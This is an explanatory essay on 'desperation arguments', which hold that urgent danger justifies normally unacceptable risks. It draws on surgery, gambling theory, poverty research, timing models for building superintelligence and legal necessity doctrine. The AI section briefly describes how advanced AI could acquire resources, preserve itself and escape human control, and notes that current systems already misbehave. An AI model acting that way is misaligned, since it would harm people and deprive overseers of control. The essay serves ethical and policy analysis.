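# Desperation arguments: when urgency is said to justify risks that would normally be unacceptable

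## What is a desperation argument, and what must it show?

A desperation argument is an argument that a normally unacceptable risk is justified because a grave danger is near and no acceptable alternative would avert it. People have argued this way for experimental surgery, breaking treaties and artificially cooling the planet. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used the name for the last of these in *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering* (2013). Some people now make a desperation argument for building very advanced AI soon.

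Two imagined cases from the debate over AI illustrate the issue. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes a family in a taxi that reaches a canal bridge just as the bridge begins to lift. The driver, annoyed at the delay, offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would decline.

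In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with the daily risk of a fatal heart attack slowly rising. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it works, the patient gains many more years in better health. Suppose the operation kills one patient in twenty and gives the others twenty years. Most people would accept that risk, even though it is five times the taxi driver's.

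Unlike the taxi passengers, the patient is already in danger, and has to weigh a background risk (the danger per year of continuing without the risky act) against a transition risk (the one-off chance that the act itself brings catastrophe). Christiaan Barnard, the surgeon who performed the first human heart transplant in 1967, compared a dying patient to someone whom a lion has chased to a river full of crocodiles. That person jumps in, but "you would never accept such odds if there were no lion," as Barnard is quoted in Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities.

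### The five conditions

Anyone who makes a desperation argument starts by conceding that the act carries a risk nobody should normally take. To get from there to the conclusion that the act is permissible today, they need five premises:

1. Grave danger: without the act, people face a grave harm.
2. Urgency: waiting would itself cost more than it gains, so the choice cannot be put off.
3. No alternatives: no less dangerous act that is itself acceptable would avert the danger.
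4. Prospect: judged by what people can know beforehand, the act has a real chance of success and leaves less harm overall than holding back.
5. Entitlement: those who act are entitled to impose the risk on the people who will bear it.

This list draws on several literatures. Much of it comes from the law of necessity, the defence open to someone who breaks a rule to prevent something worse. In *R. v. Latimer* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed that defence only where the peril is imminent, the accused has no reasonable legal alternative, and the harm inflicted is not out of proportion to the harm avoided. The International Court of Justice used similar terms in *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a treaty to build a system of locks. It required a "grave and imminent peril" and an act that is the "only means" of protecting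 an essential interest, and it asked whether the state pleading necessity had contributed to the emergency. In *Necessity as a Justification*, the legal scholar Donald Galloway defends the requirement of a realistic prospect of success. The entitlement requirement comes mainly from medical ethics, where it takes the form of consent, and from disputes over technologies that endanger third parties.

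### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the heart patient will be too weak for surgery within a month, no better surgeon will arrive before then, no drug helps, and the patient has heard the odds and agreed to the operation. Then all five conditions hold, and the operation offers an average of nineteen years (a 95% chance of twenty), compared with a few months without it.

Now suppose the disease never kills, but leaves the patient short of breath on stairs for the next twenty years, and the patient values each of those years at nine-tenths of a healthy one. Without surgery, the patient can expect the equivalent of eighteen healthy years; with surgery, the expected total is nineteen, even after allowing for the one-in-twenty chance of death. Surgery still offers more healthy years on average, but the patient isn't desperate. The surgeon would have to defend the operation as an elective one,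 and many patients would reasonably refuse that risk of death for an average gain of one healthy year.

How near a harm is and how soon someone must choose are separate matters. Suppose again that the disease is fatal, but that a better surgeon, who loses only one patient in a hundred, will arrive next week. The chance that the patient dies before then is one in two hundred, so waiting carries a total risk of about 1.5%, against 5% for operating today. The urgency condition therefore fails, even though the disease is as deadly as before. Conversely, a disease that takes years to kill may need surgery this week if surgery can't work later.

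If instead a drug clears the arteries as well as surgery does and kills one patient in a thousand, the no-alternatives condition fails, even if the drug causes a few weeks of nausea. A drug that left the patient in a permanent coma would hardly be an acceptable alternative, however few it killed. People can disagree about what counts as "acceptable", and the Canadian court's test also left room for judgment. An accused person did not have to exhaust every imaginable option, as long as no reasonable legal option remained.

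The prospect condition fails if the trouble lies in the heart muscle, because bypassing the arteries cannot help. A patient who survives the operation will still die of the disease when they would have died without it. The danger, urgency and lack of alternatives are as bad as before, and this is when people are most tempted to try anything. Galloway allows that a failed attempt can be justified if success was a realistic possibility beforehand, but good intentions alone do not justify it.

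Barnard's own operation is a fair test of that standard. His first patient, Louis Washkansky, lived for eighteen days, and his second survived nineteen months. Stolf (2026), in *Christiaan Neethling Barnard*, recounts that some people accused Barnard of recklessness or poor preparation, and replies that he had mastered the technique on dogs and had trained in the drugs that stop the body rejecting a transplant. This is the right kind of answer because it concerns what Barnard could know in advance. The remark about the lion doesn't answer the accusation, because a lion on the bank doesn't make the river easier to swim.

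Finally, a desperation argument must show that the people who bear the risk have agreed to it. If the patient refuses, a surgeon who operates anyway does wrong, even if the medical facts are the same and the patient still stands to gain about nineteen years. The patient must also be told the odds honestly. Barnard told Washkansky and his wife that the transplant had an 80% chance of success, a figure that the ethicists Peter Singer and Helga Kuhse later criticised as misleading. Consent is relatively simple in surgery because the person who bears the risk is also the one who stands to gain, and the surgeon can ask them. In the taxi example, the driver also asks the passengers. Häggström objects that AI companies have asked almost nobody, although the risks they take fall on eight billion people.

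### Cost-benefit reasoning, lesser evils and excuses

Desperation arguments are easy to confuse with ordinary cost-benefit arguments, but only desperation arguments concede a presumption against the act. Hamilton (2012), in *Ethical anxieties about geoengineering*, distinguishes the two when discussing the injection of sulphate particles into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The paper identifies three usual defences of spraying: that it buys time, that it responds to a climate emergency, and that it may be the best option economically. The economic defence doesn't depend on an emergency, because if spraying were the cheapest way to limit the damage from warming, that would be a reason to do it even without one.

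Even someone who thinks that only outcomes matter may have reason to keep the presumption when an act seems to lower expected harm, because people make such estimates under pressure, often with guessed probabilities and an interest in the result. In *Latimer* the court recalled an English judge's fear that necessity, loosely defined, could become "simply a mask for anarchy". A presumption determines who has to prove what. Häggström wants AI developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system, so doubt about the numbers counts against going ahead. Bostrom's approach is closer to cost-benefit reasoning. He denies that there is any risk-free baseline and compares two dangerous paths, so doubt about the numbers can count against either one. A good deal of their disagreement is about how to treat this doubt, apart from any difference in their probability estimates.

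Desperation arguments are a kind of lesser-evil argument, in which someone defends an act that is bad in itself on the ground that every other option is worse. In a lesser-evil argument, the harm may be certain and there may be no hurry, as when a government spends ten years deciding which of two villages to flood for a reservoir. A desperation argument adds urgency and concerns a risk of harm, which may never occur. It shares a weakness with other lesser-evil arguments. In a separate paper on geoengineering, Gardiner complains that such reasoning hides what is at stake in calling an act evil, including what people may still owe morally after doing it. Even if flooding the smaller village is the right decision, the government may still owe its people new homes.

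The argument must also justify taking the risk, not just excuse it. The philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) drew the distinction that most later writers use in *A Plea for Excuses*. When we justify an act, we accept responsibility for it but deny that it was bad. When we excuse it, we "admit that it was bad but don't accept full, or even any, responsibility." Marcia Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that both defences clear a person of blame and that people have found it hard to agree on exactly how they differ.

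Canadian law shows why the difference matters. In *Perka v. The Queen* (1984), the decision on which *Latimer* rests, the court treated necessity purely as an excuse. Its example was a lost climber, close to freezing, who breaks into a mountain cabin. The court reasoned that the break-in is still wrongful, but the law pardons the climber because normal human instinct compels it. Galloway objects with a second climber, who is in no danger and breaks in to fetch help for somebody else. Nobody thinks instinct compelled this climber. People approve of the act because it shows good judgement and concern for others, which are reasons to justify it rather than merely excuse it. Galloway also finds it bizarre to require that an act be both the only realistic option and the better of two options. This objection bears on the no-alternatives condition, which cannot mean that the person had no choice,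 since the patient can always decline surgery. The condition requires only that nothing safer would avert the danger.

An excuse of the Canadian kind is of little use to a company or a government. It fits someone overwhelmed by sudden peril, not an organisation that spends years planning a dangerous project with budgets and legal advice. Such an organisation needs a justification. After listing the commercial and competitive pressures on AI companies, Häggström adds that explaining a behaviour does not automatically excuse it.

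### Why the licence ends with the emergency

The emergency outweighs the presumption against the act but does not remove it. Each of the five conditions can hold at one time and not at another, and once any of them stops being true, the risk is again one that nobody should normally take. For example, a surgeon who was right to attempt a risky operation on Monday is not thereby justified in attempting one on Friday, when the patient is recovering.

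Under human rights law, a government that suspends rights in an emergency must show that each specific measure is necessary, as well as that the emergency is real. The UN Human Rights Committee set out this rule in a 2001 comment on public emergencies that threaten the life of the nation. The measures must be "exceptional and temporary", and the government's main objective must be a return to normality. The comment, in an extract that the Carter Center reproduces, also limits how long the measures may last, where they may apply and how much they may cover.

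Without that last requirement, individually acceptable risks can add up to a large one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name the highest probability of human extinction they would accept from continued AI development, and put his own figure at 2%. Häggström points out that if developers accepted a 2% risk separately for each new model, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98 to the power of 35, or slightly under one half.

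An expiry date gives no protection once an irreversible act has been done. A government can lift a curfew when the danger passes, but if a patient dies in surgery, learning a day later that a drug would have worked does not help them. The harder an act is to undo, the more important it is that all five conditions hold when it is done.

### The versions about AI

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Häggström sets out the main reasons to fear it. Human intelligence is probably far below the maximum possible, so people could build a machine much better than themselves at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and many experts now expect this within years. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Unless developers match a superintelligence's goals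 to human values, a problem known as alignment, people could lose control of it or die. Existing AI systems already misbehave in ways their developers tried to prevent. In May 2023, more than 500 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

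Some people accept that danger and still want superintelligence soon. One argument is that it might prevent many of the deaths from disease, ageing and other causes, which Bostrom puts at 170,000 a day. He calculates that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this argument, each day of a pause, meaning a deliberate delay in developing or deploying more capable AI, results in more deaths.

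Another argument is that AI might save us from other catastrophes. Aaronson uses it to defend his 2%, saying that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity. Bostrom likewise expects a well-aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons.

The remaining argument is that a less careful developer will otherwise build the technology first. It depends on marginal risk, the risk that an actor adds to what would exist anyway, rather than on the total risk of its act. Häggström finds this reasoning in the origins of the AI companies, since the founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. If that history is right, each new company also added a competitor to the race that it gave as its reason for entering. The danger it cites is then to some extent a self-made emergency, one that the company helped to bring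 about.

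## When does decision theory favour a desperate gamble?

A bet that loses money on average can still be the best choice for someone who gains nothing by falling just short of a target. Suppose a traveller has $20, needs $40 for the morning bus home, and can raise the money only at a roulette table. On an American wheel, 18 of the 38 pockets are red, and a winning bet on red pays back double the stake. If the traveller puts the whole $20 on red, the chance of getting home is 47.4%. If the traveller bets $1 at a time until the money has doubled or run out, the chance is about 10.8%.

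Small bets do badly because they give the casino's advantage more time to work. On average the casino keeps a little over five cents of every dollar bet. A single $20 bet therefore costs about $1 on average. Someone betting $1 at a time needs nearly 300 spins on average to reach either end, and loses more than $15. The mathematician Kyle Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives the general formula. If each bet wins with probability p and loses with probability q, a gambler who starts with x dollars and bets one dollar at a time reaches a target of a dollars with probability

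((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1).

For the traveller, q/p is 20/18, x is 20 and a is 40. Bets of $5 would raise the chance of success to about 40%, and bets of $10 to about 45%.

Siegrist's article explains a 1965 book by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, who proved that in an unfair game no strategy beats "bold play". A bold gambler bets everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. The result depends on the odds being bad. If red won 20 times in 38 instead of 18, the single bet would succeed 52.6% of the time and the $1 bets 89% of the time.

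Even in an unfair game, the best strategy doesn't always require risking everything at once. A gambler with $15 who needs $40 has a 34% chance under bold play, but does just as well by first betting $5 to try to reach $20. Siegrist shows that there are infinitely many equally good strategies. If the casino limits the size of bets, betting as much as the rules allow isn't always best, according to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*. Time pressure doesn't always make bold play optimal either. Chen et al. (2012) consider a gambler who survives only by reaching a target that rises with every bet, and find that bold play is still optimal for even-money bets but not for some other payouts.

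All these results take the target as given. The case for betting comes entirely from the assumption that $39 is worth no more than nothing. A traveller who could sleep in the station and borrow the fare in the morning should keep the $20.

### The desperation threshold

Some real needs are all-or-nothing in this way. A landlord can evict a tenant who pays 90% of the rent. In *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026) built their "desperation threshold model" on such needs. They assume that an extra dollar is worth little while someone's basic needs remain out of reach, a great deal when it brings those needs within reach, and little again after that. A graph of how much the person values each level of resources is then S-shaped.

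Suppose the rent is €1,000 and the tenant has €900. A bet with a 40% chance of winning €100 and a 60% chance of losing €100 loses €20 on average, but it gives the tenant a 40% chance of keeping the home. Now suppose the tenant has €1,050 and the chance of winning is 55%. The bet gains €10 on average, but the tenant should refuse it because it brings a 45% chance of eviction. The tenant's attitude to risk may be the same in both cases, but in the first the tenant can't pay the rent without winning, and in the second the tenant can already pay it.

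Du Buisson de Courson's doctoral thesis, *The desperation threshold* (2026), gives an example from football. A team that is one goal down in the last minutes of a knockout match may leave its goal empty to attack, because losing 2–0 is hardly worse than losing 1–0 and a draw is much better. Economists and biologists arrived at versions of this idea separately. In a well-known version from biology, a small bird in winter must find enough food to survive the night.

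The model requires both a "cliff", where a small loss does great harm, and a "rock bottom", where further losses do almost none. Sometimes the rock bottom exists only because somebody else bears the further losses. The thesis mentions people who can default on a debt. A borrower who will default anyway has nothing to lose by gambling with the remaining money, but the lender could lose it. The same problem arises when leaders gamble to save their own position.

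De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, tested the model on 232 adults in France and 240 in Britain, surveyed monthly for up to a year. Each survey offered seven imaginary choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a certain sum, which rose from €100 to €700. The gamble was worth €400 on average, so anyone who preferred it to a certain €500 was giving up €100 on average. They measured people's resources by comparing household income with unavoidable costs such as rent and energy. They also asked people how likely they thought they were to become destitute or to lose their home or job. Before the analysis, they registered their main prediction that as resources fell, risk taking would first fall and then rise, in a V shape.

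The results were mixed. The researchers found the V when they used people's own assessments and fitted two joined straight lines, but the turning point was so low that only 3.9% of the answers lay below it. A smooth curve did not fit the same answers significantly better than a single straight line, and the comparison of income with costs gave no clear V. The evidence that the poorest people are divided was stronger. In the 5% of answers with the worst self-assessed prospects, people accepted more than four of the seven gambles 12% of the time, compared with 6% in the whole sample, but they also refused every gamble 24% of the time, compared with 17% overall. No money was at stake, and the study couldn't show that poverty caused the choices. Someone panicking for an unrelated reason might both fear destitution and feel ready to gamble.

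Other studies support a qualified version of the model. In *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, participants in a short anonymous game stole more when they fell below a threshold, although they could lose only a small cash bonus. *Living on the Edge* (Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues, 2026) studied people's experiences of poverty and found that most of those just above the threshold put safety first. People turned to risky or antisocial behaviour, such as stealing, only in rare cases of severe hardship when they had no outside support.

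### When waiting makes the act safer

The traveller has to raise the money by morning, but someone considering a dangerous act can often wait, and the act may become safer in the meantime. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this choice for superintelligence, but the same reasoning applies to surgery or any other risky act that might end a continuing danger.

Let h be the background risk per year, which the model treats as constant. Let r(t) be the transition risk if people act after t years. It starts at r0 and falls at a rate s as they learn to make the act safer, so that r(t) = r0·exp(−st). People survive the wait with probability exp(−ht), and the act then succeeds with probability 1 − r(t). The overall chance of success is therefore

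P(t) = exp(−ht) × (1 − r0·exp(−st)).

To find the best time to act, compare what a little more waiting gains and costs. Each further year lowers the transition risk by about s × r. It also brings a chance h that catastrophe strikes first, but this matters only in the fraction 1 − r of cases in which the act would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as s × r is greater than h × (1 − r). At the best moment the two are equal, which gives

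r* = h / (h + s).

People should act once the transition risk has fallen to r*. This takes ln(r0/r*)/s years, or no time if the risk is already that low. The table shows the results when the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| Background risk per year | Acceptable transition risk | Best wait | Chance of success now | Chance of success after the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
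| 0.1% | about 1% | 30 years | 80% | 96% |
| 1% | about 9% | 8 years | 80% | 84% |
| 2.5% | 20% | none | 80% | 80% |

With these numbers, the urgency condition holds today only if the background risk of catastrophe is at least 2.5% a year, or 22% every ten years. A lower background risk can still justify accepting a substantial transition risk later. But waiting too long can be worse than acting immediately, as it is when the background risk is 1% a year and waiting thirty years gives a 73% chance of success.

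Faster safety progress makes it worth waiting for a lower risk, but it also brings that lower risk sooner. With a background risk of 1% and a starting transition risk of 20%, people should act at once if the transition risk falls by 4% a year or less, because waiting gains too little. They should wait about eight years if it falls by 10% a year, and less than five years if it falls by 50%.

If waiting brings no safety progress, s is zero and r* is 100%. Under the model, people should then act immediately, however dangerous the act is. For example, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, they could expect to survive for another thousand years on average, but they should still take a 99% risk of immediate extinction. This is because only the chance of eventually reaching permanent safety matters in the model, and a constant background risk, however small, eventually kills everyone. The thousand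 years therefore have no value in the model, just as $39 has none for the traveller.

Two assumptions produce this result: that success ends the background risk for good, and that only the final outcome matters. Suppose instead that a smaller risk, h1, remains each year after success, and that people want to maximise the expected number of years they survive. Success is then worth 1/h1 years on average, and the years before the act count too. The best moment comes when h1 + s × r = h × (1 − r), so the acceptable risk becomes

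r* = (h − h1) / (h + s).

An act that removes only half the danger therefore justifies only half the risk. With a background risk of 1% a year and safety progress of 10%, the acceptable transition risk drops from about 9% to 4.5%, and the wait lengthens from eight years to fifteen. With no safety progress, doubling the expected thousand years would justify a risk of up to 50%, but not 99%. If success removes none of the danger, no transition risk is worth taking for the sake of survival.

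The background risk may also change by itself. There is more reason to act early if it is rising, but if it is temporary, people may do better to wait for it to pass. Suppose a danger of 1% a year will last for ten years and then disappear. The chance of surviving it without the risky act is 90%, compared with the 84% in the table.

People also care about more than survival. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares futures with and without transformative AI by how much people consume as well as how long they survive. The extinction risk worth accepting is higher if AI makes the economy grow faster, but much lower if people are more risk-averse, which in such models means that extra consumption adds less and less to their welfare. If the best possible life were worth one and a half times an ordinary life of the same length, the highest acceptable chance of death to get it would be one in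 three, and if it were worth ten times an ordinary life, 90%. In the paper's model, more patient people would also accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, because they give more weight to the later benefits. Bostrom's fuller models likewise include the quality of life and the weight people give to the future.

Binder's model also assumes that safety improves simply because time passes. In practice, it depends on what people do while they wait. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI developer that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable systems, and safety research. The value of a month's pause is roughly

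m × A − w,

where m is the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of spending another month with the systems that already exist. Gan measures danger as a hazard, meaning the rate at which catastrophes would occur.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that developing AI at full speed for 18 months, until it outperforms top human experts at almost everything, would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan's example starts from that figure. In the example, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, so a one-month pause at the start would lower the 75% to about 72%. If the developer also used its research computing for safety work during the pause, it would learn about twice as fast, and the month would be worth more than twice as much. After the sixteenth month, an ordinary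 pause does more harm than good, because the existing system is already dangerous and little of the danger is still to come.

Starting the pause early isn't always best, though. If stronger systems make safety research more productive and older knowledge gradually becomes obsolete, the best time to begin a year's pause can move to the ninth month. Gan's example also shows that background risk can come from the developer's own work, as well as from nature or other people, since by the end the developer is in a hurry partly because of the system it has just built.

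### Irreversible acts and later chances

In Binder's model, people already know that they want to act, and wait only for the act to become safer. In other cases, people may also wait to learn whether they should act at all. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value", and traces the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and, separately, by Henry. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) relates it to a similar result about irreversible business investments.

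Suppose a government is considering a dam. There is a 60% chance that it would bring a net benefit of $100 million, and a 40% chance that it would do $100 million of net damage by destroying something irreplaceable in the valley. Building today is worth $20 million on average. A year-long survey would show which outcome to expect, but the delay would reduce the benefit to $90 million. Waiting is worth $54 million on average, because the government would have a 60% chance of gaining $90 million and would not build if the survey predicted damage. It should wait even though the dam looks worthwhile today, and even if it has no aversion to risk. If it could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, it could build now and find out later.

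This argument for delay works only if people will learn something useful before they have to choose. A patient whose test results will arrive after the last possible date for surgery gains nothing by waiting for them. Delay can also be irreversible. The patient may die during the wait, and a flood may destroy a town if the government postpones building a barrier. When both choices would cause permanent losses, irreversibility alone is not enough to decide between them, and people have to compare the losses.

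Sometimes people can learn what a technology does only by using it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) analyse a technology that a firm can expand but not withdraw. Expanding it reveals some of its effects, while others become visible only with time. Fast expansion may cause harm that the firm can't undo once it discovers it, but slow expansion delays the benefits of a technology that may turn out to be good. They propose a limit on how fast the technology may grow, which a regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, and prove that this gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. So the need to learn from experience is a reason for some expansion, but it doesn't justify going as fast as possible.

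The common argument that even a small chance is better than nothing fails when taking that chance rules out a better one later. For example, a dying patient could take an experimental drug today with a 5% chance of a cure. A transplant will be possible in a month. The patient has a 70% chance of living that long, and the transplant works 60% of the time, so the chance of survival without the drug is 42%. If the drug does no harm when it fails, the patient should take it, because it raises the chance of survival to about 45%. But if a failed dose makes the transplant impossible, taking the drug cuts the chance of survival from 42% to 5%.

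A desperate gamble should therefore be compared with everything that might still save the person who declines it. A football team that is a goal down after twenty minutes shouldn't leave its goal empty, because it has seventy minutes left to equalise. Similarly, people who are below a desperation threshold but may still receive help could lose that help by gambling, which may be why Wolff and colleagues found risky behaviour mainly among those with no support at all.

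### Rights, consent and the source of the numbers

In these models, a single person or an imaginary planner takes the risk and receives the benefits, as when the traveller gambles with their own money. When Binder's model covers all of humanity, the result is the same whether the people at risk have agreed to the plan, refused it or never heard of it. A favourable result helps to show that the urgency and prospect conditions hold, but it has no bearing on the entitlement condition, just as good odds don't entitle a surgeon to operate on a patient who refuses.

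People may also face different background risks. Under the assumptions in the table, someone with a risk of 2.5% a year would do best to act today, while someone with a risk of 0.1% a year would do best to wait thirty years. If a single act affects them both, we can't decide whose date should prevail just by calculating the best date for each.

This difference matters when one actor can decide for everyone. A government that fears being overthrown might use its own chance of losing power as the background risk. If that chance is 1% a year and the danger to humanity is 0.1%, the government would accept a transition risk of 9% when humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1%. Safety research can then backfire, because lowering the transition risk from 12% to 8% may persuade the government to act years before it would be in humanity's interest.

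The inputs are also very uncertain. Gan notes that nobody has measured s, which describes how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. For r0, the starting risk, Gan cites 75% from the AI Futures Project, 25% from another forecasting group, Samotsvety, and medians of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. These estimates cover different events and periods, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, if the background risk is 1% a year and safety improves by 10% a year, the best wait is 21 years for a starting risk of 75%, ten years for 25%, and none for 5%. People can therefore support either acting now or waiting two decades, depending on which respectable estimate they choose.

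Often the people who want to take the risk also supply the numbers used to assess it. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the firm may know more about its technology than the regulator does, and may gain more than society if things go well or suffer less if they go badly. They set the speed limit using only what the regulator can learn, so it doesn't depend on the firm's account of the danger.

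## What do law, the ethics of war and emergency medicine require?

Governments that plead an emergency usually supply the evidence for it and, at the time, judge that evidence themselves. On 4 August 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, defended the occupation of neutral Belgium and Luxembourg by telling parliament that necessity knows no law. The International Law Commission (2007), a UN body of legal experts, cites this as perhaps the classic abuse of the plea. Lawyers, philosophers of war and doctors have tried to write stricter rules for when an emergency permits what they normally forbid.

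### When a state breaks its promises

Article 25 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility sets out when a state may plead necessity for breaking an international obligation. As in the International Court of Justice's test, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and the state must not have contributed to the situation. The act also must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation itself rules it out.

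Under the Commission's commentary, the state must establish the peril objectively, on the evidence reasonably available at the time, though some uncertainty about the future may remain. The plea fails if the state had a lawful alternative, even a more expensive or less convenient one. Working with other states or through an international organisation counts as an alternative. A state that contributed to the emergency loses the plea only if its contribution was substantial. Under Article 26, no emergency excuses genocide, slavery, torture or a breach of the few other rules from which states may never depart.

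Britain probably came close to meeting the test in 1967, when the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and oil threatened the English coast. After several other remedies failed, the government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, but stressed that the danger was extreme and that everything else had failed. No state protested.

Hungary failed the test in the dispute over the Danube dams. In a 1977 treaty, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a power station at Gabčíkovo that would release water at peak demand, and a second dam downstream at Nagymaros to even out the changes in water level. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it in October because it feared the project would ruin wetlands and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

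The International Court of Justice readily accepted that these were essential interests. But Hungary's Academy of Sciences had reported that it did not know enough about the environmental risks, and the court held that uncertainty, however serious, could not establish a peril. A distant danger can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable, but the harm Hungary feared from the reservoirs was distant and uncertain.

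Hungary also had alternatives. It could have added gravel to the river below the dam to counter erosion, and purified river water for Budapest. Both would have cost more, which the court treated as irrelevant, and the two governments were still negotiating changes to the project. Finally, Hungary had signed the treaty after many technical studies, asked for slower work in 1983, and agreed in February 1989 to finish 15 months sooner, then stopped work three months later. The court found that even if there had been an emergency, Hungary had helped to cause it. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether Hungary had seriously harmed an essential interest of Czechoslovakia.

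Article 25 protects existing obligations, so doubt counts against whichever party wants to break one, whether by doing something dangerous or by refusing to. Here it counted against the cautious party, Hungary, which wanted to stop building because nobody understood the risks. The judgment is therefore not a rule in favour of caution. Czechoslovakia lost as well. It was entitled to prepare its own diversion of the river but not to put it into operation, and each side had to compensate the other, according to the International Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997).

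Tribunals disagreed much more about Argentina. The government had promised foreign investors in gas companies that it would calculate tariffs in dollars and raise them in line with American prices. It cancelled these promises during the financial crisis of 2001 and 2002, and investors brought claims at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), the tribunal accepted that a state of necessity had existed from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003. Unemployment had reached almost 25%, a quarter of the population could not afford enough food, and tens of people had died in riots. A year earlier, the tribunal for another American investor, CMS, had judged the same crisis severe but short of total collapse. It rejected the plea of necessity and awarded CMS $133.2 million.

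The tribunals differed most clearly over the "only way" requirement. The CMS tribunal noted that economists had proposed other measures, such as adopting the dollar outright or paying subsidies directly to those affected, and concluded that Argentina had a choice. The LG&E tribunal held that an economic recovery package was the only possible response, even if the government could have drafted it differently. Their conclusions depended on how broadly each tribunal described the act. Argentina had to take drastic economic action, but that did not mean it had to break these particular promises. People who make desperation arguments can similarly reason from "something must be done" to "my plan must be carried out".

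The CMS and LG&E tribunals also disagreed about whether Argentina had caused its own crisis. The CMS tribunal found that government policies going back to the 1980s had contributed substantially. The LG&E tribunal said that the investors had not proved this. *International Investment Law and the Host State’s Power to Handle Economic Crises* criticizes the LG&E tribunal for putting the burden of proof on the wrong side. The tribunals may have differed partly because the LG&E tribunal relied mainly on a clause in the investment treaty that allowed measures necessary for public order and essential security, and used Article 25 only to support its reading.

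Later decisions did not settle the matter. According to figures compiled by the IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, one review committee annulled the entire award against Argentina in the Sempra case in June 2010. A month later, another annulled much of the award in the Enron case, including an order to pay $106.2 million. Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra* reports that the Enron committee questioned whether "only way" could be meant literally, since there is always more than one way to respond to a crisis. The condition makes more sense if the only alternatives that count are those that would avert the danger and that the state could survive.

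A successful plea of necessity excuses a state only while the emergency lasts. Argentina kept extending its emergency law, but the LG&E tribunal ignored the extensions and held that the country's obligations revived on 27 April 2003 because the crisis had ended. The tribunal also made the investors bear their losses during the emergency. The CMS tribunal thought that a state should pay compensation even when necessity justifies the breach. Article 27 leaves open whether compensation is due.

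Some lawyers doubt that Article 25 should exist. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, points out that the court in 1997 cited the Commission's draft as proof that the rule was already customary law, and that the Commission then cited the court. Sloane also warns that international law has no reliable equivalent of the national courts and legislatures that control the necessity defence in domestic law. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, replies that the rule has deeper roots and works as a safety valve, because law that allows no exceptions may break down. Hungary's defeat gives Manton some support, but the judgment came eight years after Hungary stopped work, which would have been too late if the act had been irreversible.

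### When individuals break the criminal law

English judges refused to extend the defence of necessity to murder in *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884). After the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, the four people aboard drifted in an open boat with two tins of turnips and, later, a turtle to eat. On the twentieth day the captain, Tom Dudley, killed the 17-year-old cabin boy, Richard Parker, with the agreement of the mate, Edwin Stephens. Edmund Brooks had refused to agree, but all three ate the body. A ship rescued them four days later.

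The court convicted the men of murder even though the jury's findings were about as favourable as the defence could have hoped. The jury found that no ship had been in sight and that there was no reasonable prospect of rescue. It also found that the men would probably have died within those four days if they had not eaten the boy, who was the weakest and likely to die first. So the danger was grave, they could not wait, they had no alternative, and the killing offered a real chance of survival.

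Lord Coleridge, the chief justice, asked who was to judge such a necessity and by what measure anyone could compare the value of lives. He objected that the defence would leave the decision to the person who stood to gain from it. Under the five conditions, Dudley and Stephens failed on entitlement alone. Drawing lots might not have saved their defence either, since Coleridge called it a strange ground when an American court suggested it. The judges sentenced them to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

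The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), a model statute that many US states have drawn on, was more permissive. Its "choice of evils" rule justifies an act that someone believes necessary to avoid a harm, if that harm is greater than the one the broken law exists to prevent. The defence is unavailable if lawmakers have already settled the question another way. The rule has no separate requirement that the danger be imminent, and it does not exclude killing. The Institute's commentary gives the example of someone who breaches a dike, knowing that the water will flood a farm, because nothing else will save a town.

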